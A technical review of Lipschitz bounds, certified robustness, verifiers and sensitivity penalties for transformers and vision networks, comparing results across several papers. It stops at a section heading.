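If one layer stretches a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. Luo and colleagues prove this rule and a similar one for sums:

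$$\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f)\le\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f),\qquad \mathrm{Lip}(f+g)\le\mathrm{Lip}(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(g).$$

A residual connection returns $x+f(x)$. The term $x$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so if the block $f$ also has constant 1, the bound for the sum is 2. This bound is exact when $f(x)=x$, because the output is $2x$, but far too high when $f(x)=-x$, because the output is always zero. A 12-layer transformer has 24 residual connections, so multiplying their bounds gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, even if no block amplifies perturbations.

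Large and colleagues avoid the doubling by taking a weighted average of the input and the block's output:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha f(x),\qquad \mathrm{Lip}\le(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Lip}(f).$$

If every block has constant 1, the bound stays at 1 at any depth, but larger constants still compound. With 24 connections and $\alpha=1/24$, the network's bound is 2.7 if each block has constant 2, about 2,100 if each has constant 10, and about $10^{39}$ if each has constant 1,000.

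### Training a transformer under an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used these averaged connections in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* and enforced a bound throughout training, whereas LipsFormer guarantees its bound only at the start. They divided attention scores by $d_k$ and removed layer normalisation and every other step that rescales activations.

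Without normalisation, nothing resets the size of the tokens, so their method computes the bound in two passes. The first pass starts from a cap of 1 on the root mean square (RMS) of the input vectors and uses the weight norms to find the largest size a token can reach at each layer. The second pass uses those sizes to bound each block. For attention it relies on the inequality

$$\|\Delta y\|\le\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)\,\big(\|\Delta q\|+\|\Delta k\|+\|\Delta v\|\big),$$

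where each norm is the largest RMS of any token. The bound is 1 while queries, keys and values stay at size 1 or below, and grows with the square of their size above that.

The weight norms therefore determine the sensitivity bound, and they are easier to control with Muon than with the more common optimiser AdamW. Muon makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the update's norm never exceeds the learning rate $\eta$. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, so with Muon's bounded updates a weight norm $w$ can't grow past $1/\lambda$, the solution of $w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta=w$.

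Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the weights. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Their own "soft cap" shrinks mainly the large singular values. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then adds back $\alpha$ times the cube of the result, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the cap. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. A "hard cap" approximately lowers every singular value above the limit to the limit. In 2,400 training runs on small image networks and small transformers, the Muon optimiser reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

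At small scale, a low sensitivity bound did little harm to performance. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline. The baseline used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been carefully tuned.

The main experiment trained 145-million-parameter models to predict the next token of internet text:

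| Model | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 0.7 | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 | 34.8 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 | 36.2 | 103 |
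| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 | 39.5 | 160 |

The same architecture diverged without weight limits, so the limits kept training stable in place of layer normalisation. But matching the baseline's accuracy required four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$. The table contains no model with a bound between 10 and $10^{105}$, so it doesn't show how accurate a model with a moderate bound could be.

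Such numbers come from multiplying several factors within each attention block. With a weight norm limit of 16 and input tokens of size 1, queries, keys and values can each reach size 16, so the factor in the inequality is 256. The matrices before and after attention each contribute another factor of 16, which gives a block bound of 65,536. Tokens can also grow from layer to layer, which raises the bounds of later blocks.

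(The published formula also contains a small error. Newhouse and colleagues divide the activation function GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that its constant is 1, but then divide the bound of the feed-forward block by 1.1289 again. The reported bounds are therefore slightly too low, by at most 13% per feed-forward block.)

### Why the bound may be far too high

The calculation assumes that every token reaches its largest possible size, every softmax is at its steepest, and each layer's worst direction feeds into the next layer's. Newhouse and colleagues found that the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ operates far from this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

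Small activations don't imply small slopes, however. In the example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the output of dot-product attention stays between −10 and 10, but its slope reaches 67. Small activations do limit the distance over which a steep slope can last. If the outputs stay within a few hundred, a slope of $10^{264}$ could last for less than $10^{-260}$, and no computer would register such a small change in an ordinary activation. The bound is therefore uninformative about any perturbation an attacker could make. Measuring the Jacobian on real text, as Castin and colleagues did for single layers, would at least give a lower bound on the true constant.

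Newhouse and colleagues ran their adversarial test on small feed-forward image classifiers without attention, so it doesn't fill this gap. They compared a network trained with Muon and the soft cap, which had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, with one trained with AdamW and weight decay, which had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the Euclidean size of the attack grew. Its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. This supports a link between low bounds and robustness in small networks, although the two networks also differed in their optimisers.

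### From a bound to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier's logits $F(x)$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm, and the top logit $F_y$ leads the next by a margin $M$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the logits by some vector $u$ with $\|u\|\le L\|\delta\|$. The lead of class $y$ over another class $j$ then changes by $u_y-u_j$. This change is largest when all of $u$ is split equally between the two logits, one falling and the other rising, so it is at most $\sqrt2\,\|u\|$. The prediction can't change as long as $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|<M$, which gives the certified radius

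$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 10, the radius is $0.5/14.1$, or about 0.035. This covers a change of nine steps out of 255 in a single colour value, or about a fortieth of a step in every colour value of a 224 × 224 image. With a constant of $10^{264}$, the radius is about $10^{-265}$, which is too small to be useful.

The constants of Newhouse and colleagues must be converted before they fit this formula, because they limit the largest RMS change in any token's output relative to the largest RMS change in any token's input. An RMS change of 1 across 50,000 logits, roughly the vocabulary of GPT-2, can have a Euclidean length of 224, and the whole change could fall on two logits. After conversion, a bound of 10 and a margin of 0.5 guarantee the prediction only if no input vector changes by more than 0.00016 in RMS. Two unrelated word vectors of RMS 1 differ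 by about 1.4, so even the model with a bound of 10 would need a margin of more than 4,000 to certify a single word swap, which makes its certificate useless for text.

Edit distance may suit text better than distance between vectors. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's sensitivity with respect to an edit distance. One run of the model then certifies robustness up to a certain number of edits.

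### Certified accuracy with and without attention

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius no smaller than a stated value. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate by itself guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a model that misclassifies an image may also provably misclassify every input within the certified radius.

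A low Lipschitz constant isn't enough for high certified accuracy, because the margins could be small too, so training also has to enlarge them. One common training method adds $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ to the logits of the wrong classes, so that an image counts as correctly classified only if its margin is large enough to certify it at the target radius $\epsilon$.

Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) compared their network, LipShiFT, with CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023), a method for certifying pretrained vision transformers with L2 attention. CertViT alternates between shrinking the weights to lower each layer's constant and adjusting them to recover accuracy. LipShiFT keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with a shift that moves some of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. The shift only rearranges numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

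Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also use shifts in *LipNeXt*. Their block multiplies the features of each patch by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them to the four neighbours, and reverses the multiplication. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so the bound stays at 1 at any depth, and the linear steps don't shrink the signal. Hu et al. also prove that a convolution with a separate filter for each channel and edges that wrap around preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

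The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) for models trained without artificially generated images. BRONet is a convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Network | How patches or pixels exchange information | CIFAR-10, clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
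| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| BRONet | Convolution | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Shifts | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 |

CertViT and LipShiFT have similar clean accuracy, but LipShiFT certifies about twice as many images on CIFAR-10, nearly four times as many on CIFAR-100 and twelve times as many on Tiny ImageNet. Replacing attention may explain only part of this gap, because LipShiFT also trains for large margins from the start, while CertViT adapts a network pretrained without a Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

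LipShiFT's certificates also rely on a correction that Menon and colleagues describe as empirical. They multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of activations that dropout randomly removes during training. Dropout is off during prediction, so the true constant needn't be any lower. If $p$ were 0.1, the correction would enlarge every certified radius by about 11% without proof.

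Larger networks and more data raise accuracy further. With generated training images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 63.6% and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion parameters reaches 57.0% and 41.2% at the same radius, and a separately trained version reaches 41.0% and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Without the shifts that exchange information between patches, the 256-million-parameter network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2% and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%.

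These radii are small compared with the attacks used to test transformers. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 allows every colour value to shift by about 0.65 steps out of 255. On a 224 × 224 image, even a radius of 1 allows a shift of about 0.66 steps. An attack with a per-pixel limit of 4/255 can move such an image by a Euclidean distance of about 6, so none of these certificates guarantees robustness against it.

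The validity of a certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Many programs estimate a spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a well-known certified network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues point out that this makes the validity of its constant depend on rounding throughout the computation.

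### Verifiers that bound attention around one input

A global constant has to cover every input, including those that never occur. A verifier instead takes one input and a perturbation limit, and tries to prove that the prediction stays the same for all perturbations within that limit, so it can handle ordinary softmax attention, which has no finite global constant.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) introduced the first verifier for self-attention. It propagates bounds through the network, limiting each neuron's value from below and above by linear functions of the input that hold for every allowed perturbation. If the lower bound on the final margin is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

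Attention is difficult for this method because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the perturbed input: queries with keys, and weights with values. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two such quantities with lowest values $l_a$ and $l_b$. Since $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)$ can't be negative,

$$ab\ \ge\ l_b\,a+l_a\,b-l_al_b .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $a$ and $b$, as verification requires, but it is too low by exactly $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)$. At the midpoint, this error is 0.01 if both quantities range from 0.9 to 1.1, and 1 if both range from 0 to 2, so making the ranges ten times wider makes the error a hundred times larger. Each layer passes wider ranges to the next, so verification works best for small perturbations and shallow networks.

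*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds on softmax and tested them on three small attention networks for handwritten digits and a transformer that classifies the sentiment of short texts. Transformer verification is still at a very early stage, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

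Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested five leading verifiers on problems whose answers they knew in advance. For softmax attention, they built 17 cases where they could prove that the highest score in each row stays the highest under any allowed perturbation, and that the output can't change enough to eliminate the margin. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, proved all 17 cases, in average times of 138, 140 and 6 seconds respectively. The other two could not process the attention module. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also proved all 18 cases with linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler normalisation, but the other three verifiers could not process these cases.

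Each case contained a single attention module followed by a simple classifier, so these results do not show that the verifiers can handle a whole transformer. The cases are also relatively easy to verify, because a fairly crude argument about score gaps and margins already proves them robust.

Comparison with the known answers also revealed errors in the verifiers. When Troxell and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 99.9% of the exact robust radius on some ordinary networks without attention, several verifiers wrongly reported that the prediction could change. A separate test on vulnerable networks revealed a bug that made one popular verifier report them as robust. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

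### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the transformer as it is and changes how it is used. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the most frequent prediction. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities of the two most frequent classes under this noise, and $\Psi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. As Brau and colleagues explain, $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $\Psi^{-1}(p_B)$ each change by at most $1/\sigma$ times the size of a perturbation, whatever the model is. Their difference changes by at most $2/\sigma$ times that size, so the certified radius is

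$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The transformer's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in the formula, because the noise averages out slopes that are steep only over a short distance. In the example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10, averaging over noise of standard deviation 1 in the first token would reduce the slope from 67 to about 8.

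Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which is why most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. The certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%, and lowering it takes more samples. The model must also classify noisy inputs well, or $p_A$ will be too low to certify anything.

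### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

The low accuracy of the 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 raises the question of whether a small constant prevents a transformer from representing useful functions at all. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study a design in which attention moves each token downhill on a convex function. For a token $x$ that attends to context tokens $x_j$, with $z_j=Ax_j$, the layer returns

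$$x-\eta\sum_j a_jz_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{x\cdot z_j}}{\sum_l e^{x\cdot z_l}} .$$

The sum is the gradient of $\log\sum_j e^{x\cdot z_j}$. With the context fixed, the layer's Jacobian is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the vectors $z_j$ under the attention weights. The same kind of covariance makes dot-product attention steep, but here the layer subtracts it. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $\max_j\|z_j\|^2$. If $\eta\le 2/\max_j\|z_j\|^2$, the eigenvalues of $I-\eta C$ lie between −1 and 1, so the layer can't amplify a change in $x$.

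For context tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $A=1$, the largest permitted $\eta$ is 0.02, and the slope at $x=0$ is $1-0.02\cdot66.7$, or about −0.33. The limit on $\eta$ also weakens the layer when the context vectors are large. Here, attention can move a token by at most 0.2.

To measure changes in the context, Furuya and colleagues treat it as a distribution of tokens and use the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into another. A finite constant bounds the network's sensitivity to these changes, but it depends on the range of inputs and the number of layers, and it needn't be 1.

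Their main theorem is that networks of this design can approximate any function with one numerical output that has Lipschitz constant 1 in the attending token and any chosen constant $C$ in the context. The approximation can be as close as desired on a bounded set of inputs, for any number of tokens, using only networks that obey the same two limits. They prove this by showing that the maximum and minimum of any two such networks are also in this class, and that for any two inputs and any two values the limits permit there, some network in the class takes those values. Combining these networks through maxima and minima approximates the target function.

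This design can therefore represent any function with a low constant while keeping its own constant low. The theorem doesn't show how large the network must be or whether training would find it. It also assumes that the complete network obeys the limits but gives no practical way to enforce them, because the matrices at the start and end of the network are unrestricted and the permitted $\eta$ in each layer depends on a range of inputs that is hard to estimate. Extending the result to classifiers with many logits will probably require a different proof, because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum.

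## Training penalties that make standard attention less sensitive

A transformer loses much of its accuracy under a strict Lipschitz bound, and a loose bound is too weak to give a useful robustness guarantee. Training penalties are a less demanding alternative. They leave dot-product attention unchanged and add a term to the training loss that grows with some measure of sensitivity, so the optimiser trades some accuracy for lower sensitivity. Penalties don't guarantee robustness, so their benefit, if any, has to be measured by testing accuracy under attack.

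Yudin and colleagues' bound on an attention head's Jacobian includes two quantities that training can penalise. SpecFormer penalises the norms of the weight matrices, and JaSMin penalises the softmax slope $\kappa_i$ of each row of attention weights. ART instead penalises bounds on all the entries of the Jacobian at once.

### SpecFormer: smaller weight matrices

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, add the squared spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices of every head $h$ in every layer $l$ to the classification loss:

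$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\Big(\|W_Q^{l,h}\|^2+\|W_K^{l,h}\|^2+\|W_V^{l,h}\|^2\Big).$$

A smaller $W_V$ reduces all three terms of the Jacobian, including the value term, through which most ordinary attacks work. Smaller $W_Q$ and $W_K$ reduce only the key and query terms. A more general penalty gives each kind of matrix its own $\lambda$.

Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method uses power iteration. It keeps two vectors, $u$ and $v$, for each matrix and updates them by

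$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \|W\|\approx u^\top Wv .$$

The weights change little between steps, so one update per step is enough. The gradient of $\|W\|^2$ is $2\|W\|uv^\top$, so the penalty shrinks each matrix only in the direction it stretches most, whereas weight decay shrinks it in every direction.

The penalty can be reduced without making the network less sensitive, because it leaves out the output matrix $W_O$ that follows the heads. Dividing $W_V$ by 10 and multiplying $W_O$ by 10 cuts the $W_V$ term of the penalty a hundredfold without changing what the network computes. Enlarging the gain of the preceding layer normalisation similarly allows all three penalised matrices to shrink. Ordinary weight decay discourages such rescaling but doesn't rule it out.

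### SpecFormer under attack

Hu, Zheng and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained models for 40 epochs on smaller datasets. They also tested L2 attention, LipschitzNorm and LipsFormer under attack, which the original papers had not done. The table gives their results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255 after standard training and 8/255 after adversarial training.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 2 steps | AutoAttack | Clean, adversarially trained | AutoAttack, adversarially trained |
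|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 93.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 82.7 | 48.3 |
| SpecFormer | 96.5 | 52.9 | 10.4 | 87.2 | 48.8 |
| L2 attention | 90.7 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 68.9 | 39.8 |
| LipschitzNorm | 86.7 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 53.0 | 29.1 |
| LipsFormer | 83.3 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 38.5 | 21.6 |

After standard training, SpecFormer gains 21 points under two steps of PGD but only 1.3 under AutoAttack. The same happens with two other models on CIFAR-10. DeiT-S gains 22 points under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack, while ConViT-S, a transformer with some built-in convolutional structure, gains 19 under PGD and loses 1.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain disappears under the stronger attack. AutoAttack gains are larger on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, where ViT-B's accuracy rises from 11.6% to 20.0%.

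The three bounded designs did worse than the ordinary ViT-B in every column. This is direct evidence against the idea that a finite Lipschitz constant makes an attention layer robust in practice, but it isn't conclusive, because the pretrained weights suit dot-product attention and a model with a different attention function may not recover in 40 epochs. In a small Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, L2 attention roughly matched the ordinary version on CIFAR-10. With ConViT and adversarial training, L2 attention stayed at 10% accuracy on Imagenette, no better than guessing.

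When SpecFormer is combined with adversarial training, little of the benefit remains. Across the three larger models and three datasets, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack in seven of nine cases, by an average of 0.5 points over all nine. For ViT-B it helped only on CIFAR-10:

| Adversarially trained ViT-B | Clean accuracy, ordinary → SpecFormer (%) | AutoAttack, ordinary → SpecFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|
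| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 → 87.2 | 48.3 → 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 → 54.9 | 26.1 → 22.8 |
| Imagenette | 91.4 → 89.8 | 64.4 → 62.0 |

The results for small models are harder to trust. The adversarially trained ViT-S with the penalty has 47.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 31.9% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack includes two stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it shouldn't be 15 points higher at the same perturbation limit. The ordinary ViT-S has the same discrepancy, which suggests that one of the attacks was run incorrectly. In a separate test of 12 penalty settings on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model had between 31.2% and 32.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 35.5% for the ordinary ViT-S.

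Yudin and colleagues later retested SpecFormer on CIFAR-100 with a stronger baseline, an ordinary ViT-B that reached 91% clean accuracy, compared with 78% for the baseline in the SpecFormer paper. Across 12 penalty settings, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 ranged from 12.3% to 14.3%, compared with 12.9% without the penalty. The penalty also hardly changed the whole model's average local Lipschitz constant, measured on the test images. SpecFormer's large gains in clean and PGD accuracy may therefore be largely due to a weak baseline that almost any regularisation could have improved.

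### JaSMin: less sensitive rows of attention weights

JaSMin leaves the weight matrices alone and penalises the softmax slope. Write $a_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th largest attention weight in a row and define

$$g_k(a)=a_{(k)}\big(1-a_{(k)}+a_{(k+1)}\big).$$

The quantity $g_1$ is the close upper estimate of the slope $\kappa_i$ from the two largest weights. For each head, the first version of JaSMin computes $g_1$ for every row, takes the largest and adds its logarithm to the loss:

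$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\max_i\,\log g_1\big(a_i^{l,h}\big).$$

Yudin and colleagues call this version $k=0$. It favours rows that are either nearly one-hot or nearly uniform. For example, forcing $g_1$ below 0.09 rules out every row whose largest weight is between 0.1 and 0.9.

The second version replaces $g_1$ with the ratio $g_1/g_k$ for some $k>1$. The ratio is smallest when the $k$ largest weights are equal, so this version favours spreading attention over at least $k$ tokens. If the ratio is 1 and $k=10$, the softmax slope is at most 0.113. An exactly one-hot row would make $g_k$ zero, so the method adds about $10^{-6}$ to the denominator. This version doesn't work with the masked attention of most language models, because the first $k-1$ tokens of a text have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

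Three example rows show how the penalties differ:

| Attention weights in the row | $\log g_1$ | $\log(g_1/g_{10})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one token, 0.005 on each of 20 others | −2.36 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 on each of two tokens, 0.005 on each of 20 others | −0.80 | 4.50 |

Both versions penalise the near tie between two tokens most. The first penalises the other two rows almost equally, while the second penalises the even row much less than the remaining one.

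Neither version directly limits the value term, and one-hot rows can enlarge it. *PatchGuard* (2025), which presents a method for finding anomalies in images, argues that a layer is easier to attack when its attention is sparse, meaning that each token attends to only a few others. In its test, brain scans were sorted into five groups by how widely attention spread in the last layer of a ViT. Attacks did less damage in the groups with wider attention, with and without adversarial training, but the groups contained different scans, so some other difference between the scans could explain the result. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also argues that softmax layers with more concentrated attention are more susceptible to perturbations, though it studies the stability of attention maps as explanations, not of predictions.

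The experiments don't clearly favour either pattern. The table shows results for ViT-B on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs, with four steps of PGD and ten of AutoAttack.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 91.05 | 39.86 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| SpecFormer, strongest setting | 90.06 | 37.65 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
| JaSMin, $k=0$, $\lambda=0.01$ | 88.83 | 41.38 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
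| JaSMin, $k=10$, $\lambda=0.001$ | 91.08 | 42.34 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

Even the best JaSMin model has very little robustness. When AutoAttack changes each colour value by at most two steps, that model gets about 96 of 100 images wrong, compared with about 98 for the ordinary model. It also gets about two more clean images per 100 wrong than the ordinary model. The adversarially trained ViT-B of Hu, Zheng and colleagues still classified 26% of images correctly on the same dataset against changes four times as large.

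Part of the difference between the two JaSMin rows comes from $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.8% for $k=0$, 3.5% for $k=10$ and 2.5% for $k=30$, and clean accuracy also fell as $k$ increased. On Imagenette, however, $k=70$, the widest spread that Yudin and colleagues report, did best. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to 12.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.0% to 96.4%. On CIFAR-10, the strongest SpecFormer setting and JaSMin with $k=0$ tied at 4.4% under AutoAttack, and SpecFormer's clean accuracy was a point higher.

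JaSMin reduces sensitivity as intended. On the CIFAR-100 test images, it considerably lowered the local Lipschitz constant of the whole model, measured from the output of the patch embedding onwards, but robust accuracy barely changed.

### ART: penalising every entry of the Jacobian

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, object that a single Lipschitz constant hides which input affects which output. Their attention sensitivity tensor has one entry for every pair of an output number and an input number. If $y_{if}$ is entry $f$ of output $i$ and $x_{jg}$ is entry $g$ of token $j$, the tensor must satisfy

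$$\left|\frac{\partial y_{if}}{\partial x_{jg}}\right|\le T_{ifjg}\quad\text{for every input in a chosen set.}$$

It therefore bounds the slope over a whole region, unlike the penalties on individual attention rows. The training loss is $(1-\lambda)\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda\sum T_{ifjg}$, where the sum runs over all entries in all attention layers.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range of values it can take. The algorithm starts with a range for every entry of the input and computes ranges for the queries, keys and values, then for the scores, the attention weights and finally each derivative. Each tensor entry is the larger absolute value of the two endpoints of the corresponding derivative's range.

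The ranges are valid but can be very loose. For example, if two scores each lie between −1 and 1, the weight on the first token can be at most 0.88. The formula in *ART* divides the highest numerator by the lowest denominator and gives a limit of 3.7, although no attention weight can exceed 1. Later steps multiply such errors together.

The tensor is also very large, with about 3.2 billion entries for one BERT head on a 256-token text. Yet the reported training time is only about 1% longer than for ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiments probably used an approximation that takes less compute. The paper refers to a gradient-based approximation in its certification test.

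Two of the paper's theoretical claims don't hold as stated. The first is that the largest tensor entry is a Lipschitz constant when input and output changes are both measured by their largest entry. If a function adds up 100 inputs, every derivative is 1, but raising each input by 0.01 raises the output by 1, which is 100 times as much. The correct constant is the largest sum of entries for any one output. The second claim is that a prediction is certified within a given radius if the predicted class's logit changes by less than its margin. But if the margin is 1, that logit can fall by 0.6 while another class's logit rises by 0.6, which flips the prediction. The reported certified accuracy of 93.8% on IMDB film reviews at a radius of 1 is therefore not a proof of robustness. It also exceeds the model's clean accuracy of 91.9%, because it counts stable predictions whether or not they are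 correct.

### ART's results on text and images

For text, Bouri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews and on QNLI, a task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question. They attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms; BERT-Attack, which takes replacements from a language model; and TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with typing errors. The attacks could change at most 40% of the words. The defense FreeLB++ uses adversarial training on perturbed word vectors, while the defense DSRM estimates the risk from shifts in the data without generating attacks.

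| Accuracy (%), IMDB / QNLI | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.1 / 90.6 | 10.3 / 5.8 | 5.8 / 3.5 | 5.3 / 10.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 / 91.1 | 45.3 / 16.4 | 40.6 / 20.7 | 36.6 / 30.2 |
| DSRM | 93.4 / 90.1 | 56.3 / 27.6 | 54.1 / 20.4 | 67.2 / 37.1 |
| ART | 91.9 / 90.7 | 85.3 / 64.5 | 72.9 / 43.4 | 78.3 / 42.3 |

These are by far the largest gains of any penalty, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Vanishing gradients can't fully explain them either, because TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's output changes when each one is deleted, although Bouri and colleagues describe it as gradient-based. A model with saturated output probabilities could still mislead such an attack.

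In a test of nine values of $\lambda$ on IMDB, eight give a clean accuracy between 99.6% and 99.9%, far above the 93.5% of the best model in the main comparison. Only $\lambda=0.2$ matches the main result. The evaluation of the other eight may have included training examples, so their accuracies call for caution.

The image tests used only FGSM and two steps of PGD:

| ViT-S, clean / FGSM / PGD (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
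|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 / 45.6 / 22.4 | 63.5 / 19.8 / 7.0 | 94.2 / 72.6 / 48.0 |
| SpecFormer | 88.5 / 50.6 / 29.5 | 69.8 / 23.9 / 9.7 | 97.2 / 84.2 / 61.6 |
| ART | 85.1 / 51.2 / 48.3 | 62.2 / 25.5 / 26.3 | 99.2 / 85.2 / 62.0 |

The paper gives the attack limit as 8/255, but its figures for all the other methods are identical to those in *SpecFormer*, which used 2/255. Either the stated limit is wrong or the comparison mixes two limits. With ConViT on CIFAR-100, ART also raises clean accuracy from 64.7% to 85.7%. A penalty on sensitivity is unlikely to produce that gain by itself, so the training probably differed in other ways.

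On CIFAR-100, the ViT-S with ART is slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, but PGD ran for only two steps, so a badly chosen step size could also be the cause. Nobody has reported how much of ART's gain remains under AutoAttack.

In a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the sum of all tensor entries in a layer from 824–5,382 to 0.02–0.04. The spectral norm can't exceed that sum, so if the figures are right, an attention layer passes on at most 4% of any small change before the output matrix is applied. A ViT's class token receives information about the image only through attention, so later steps must amplify what little gets through. The penalty doesn't cover those steps, which also amplify an attacker's perturbation.

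### Whether the attacks were strong enough

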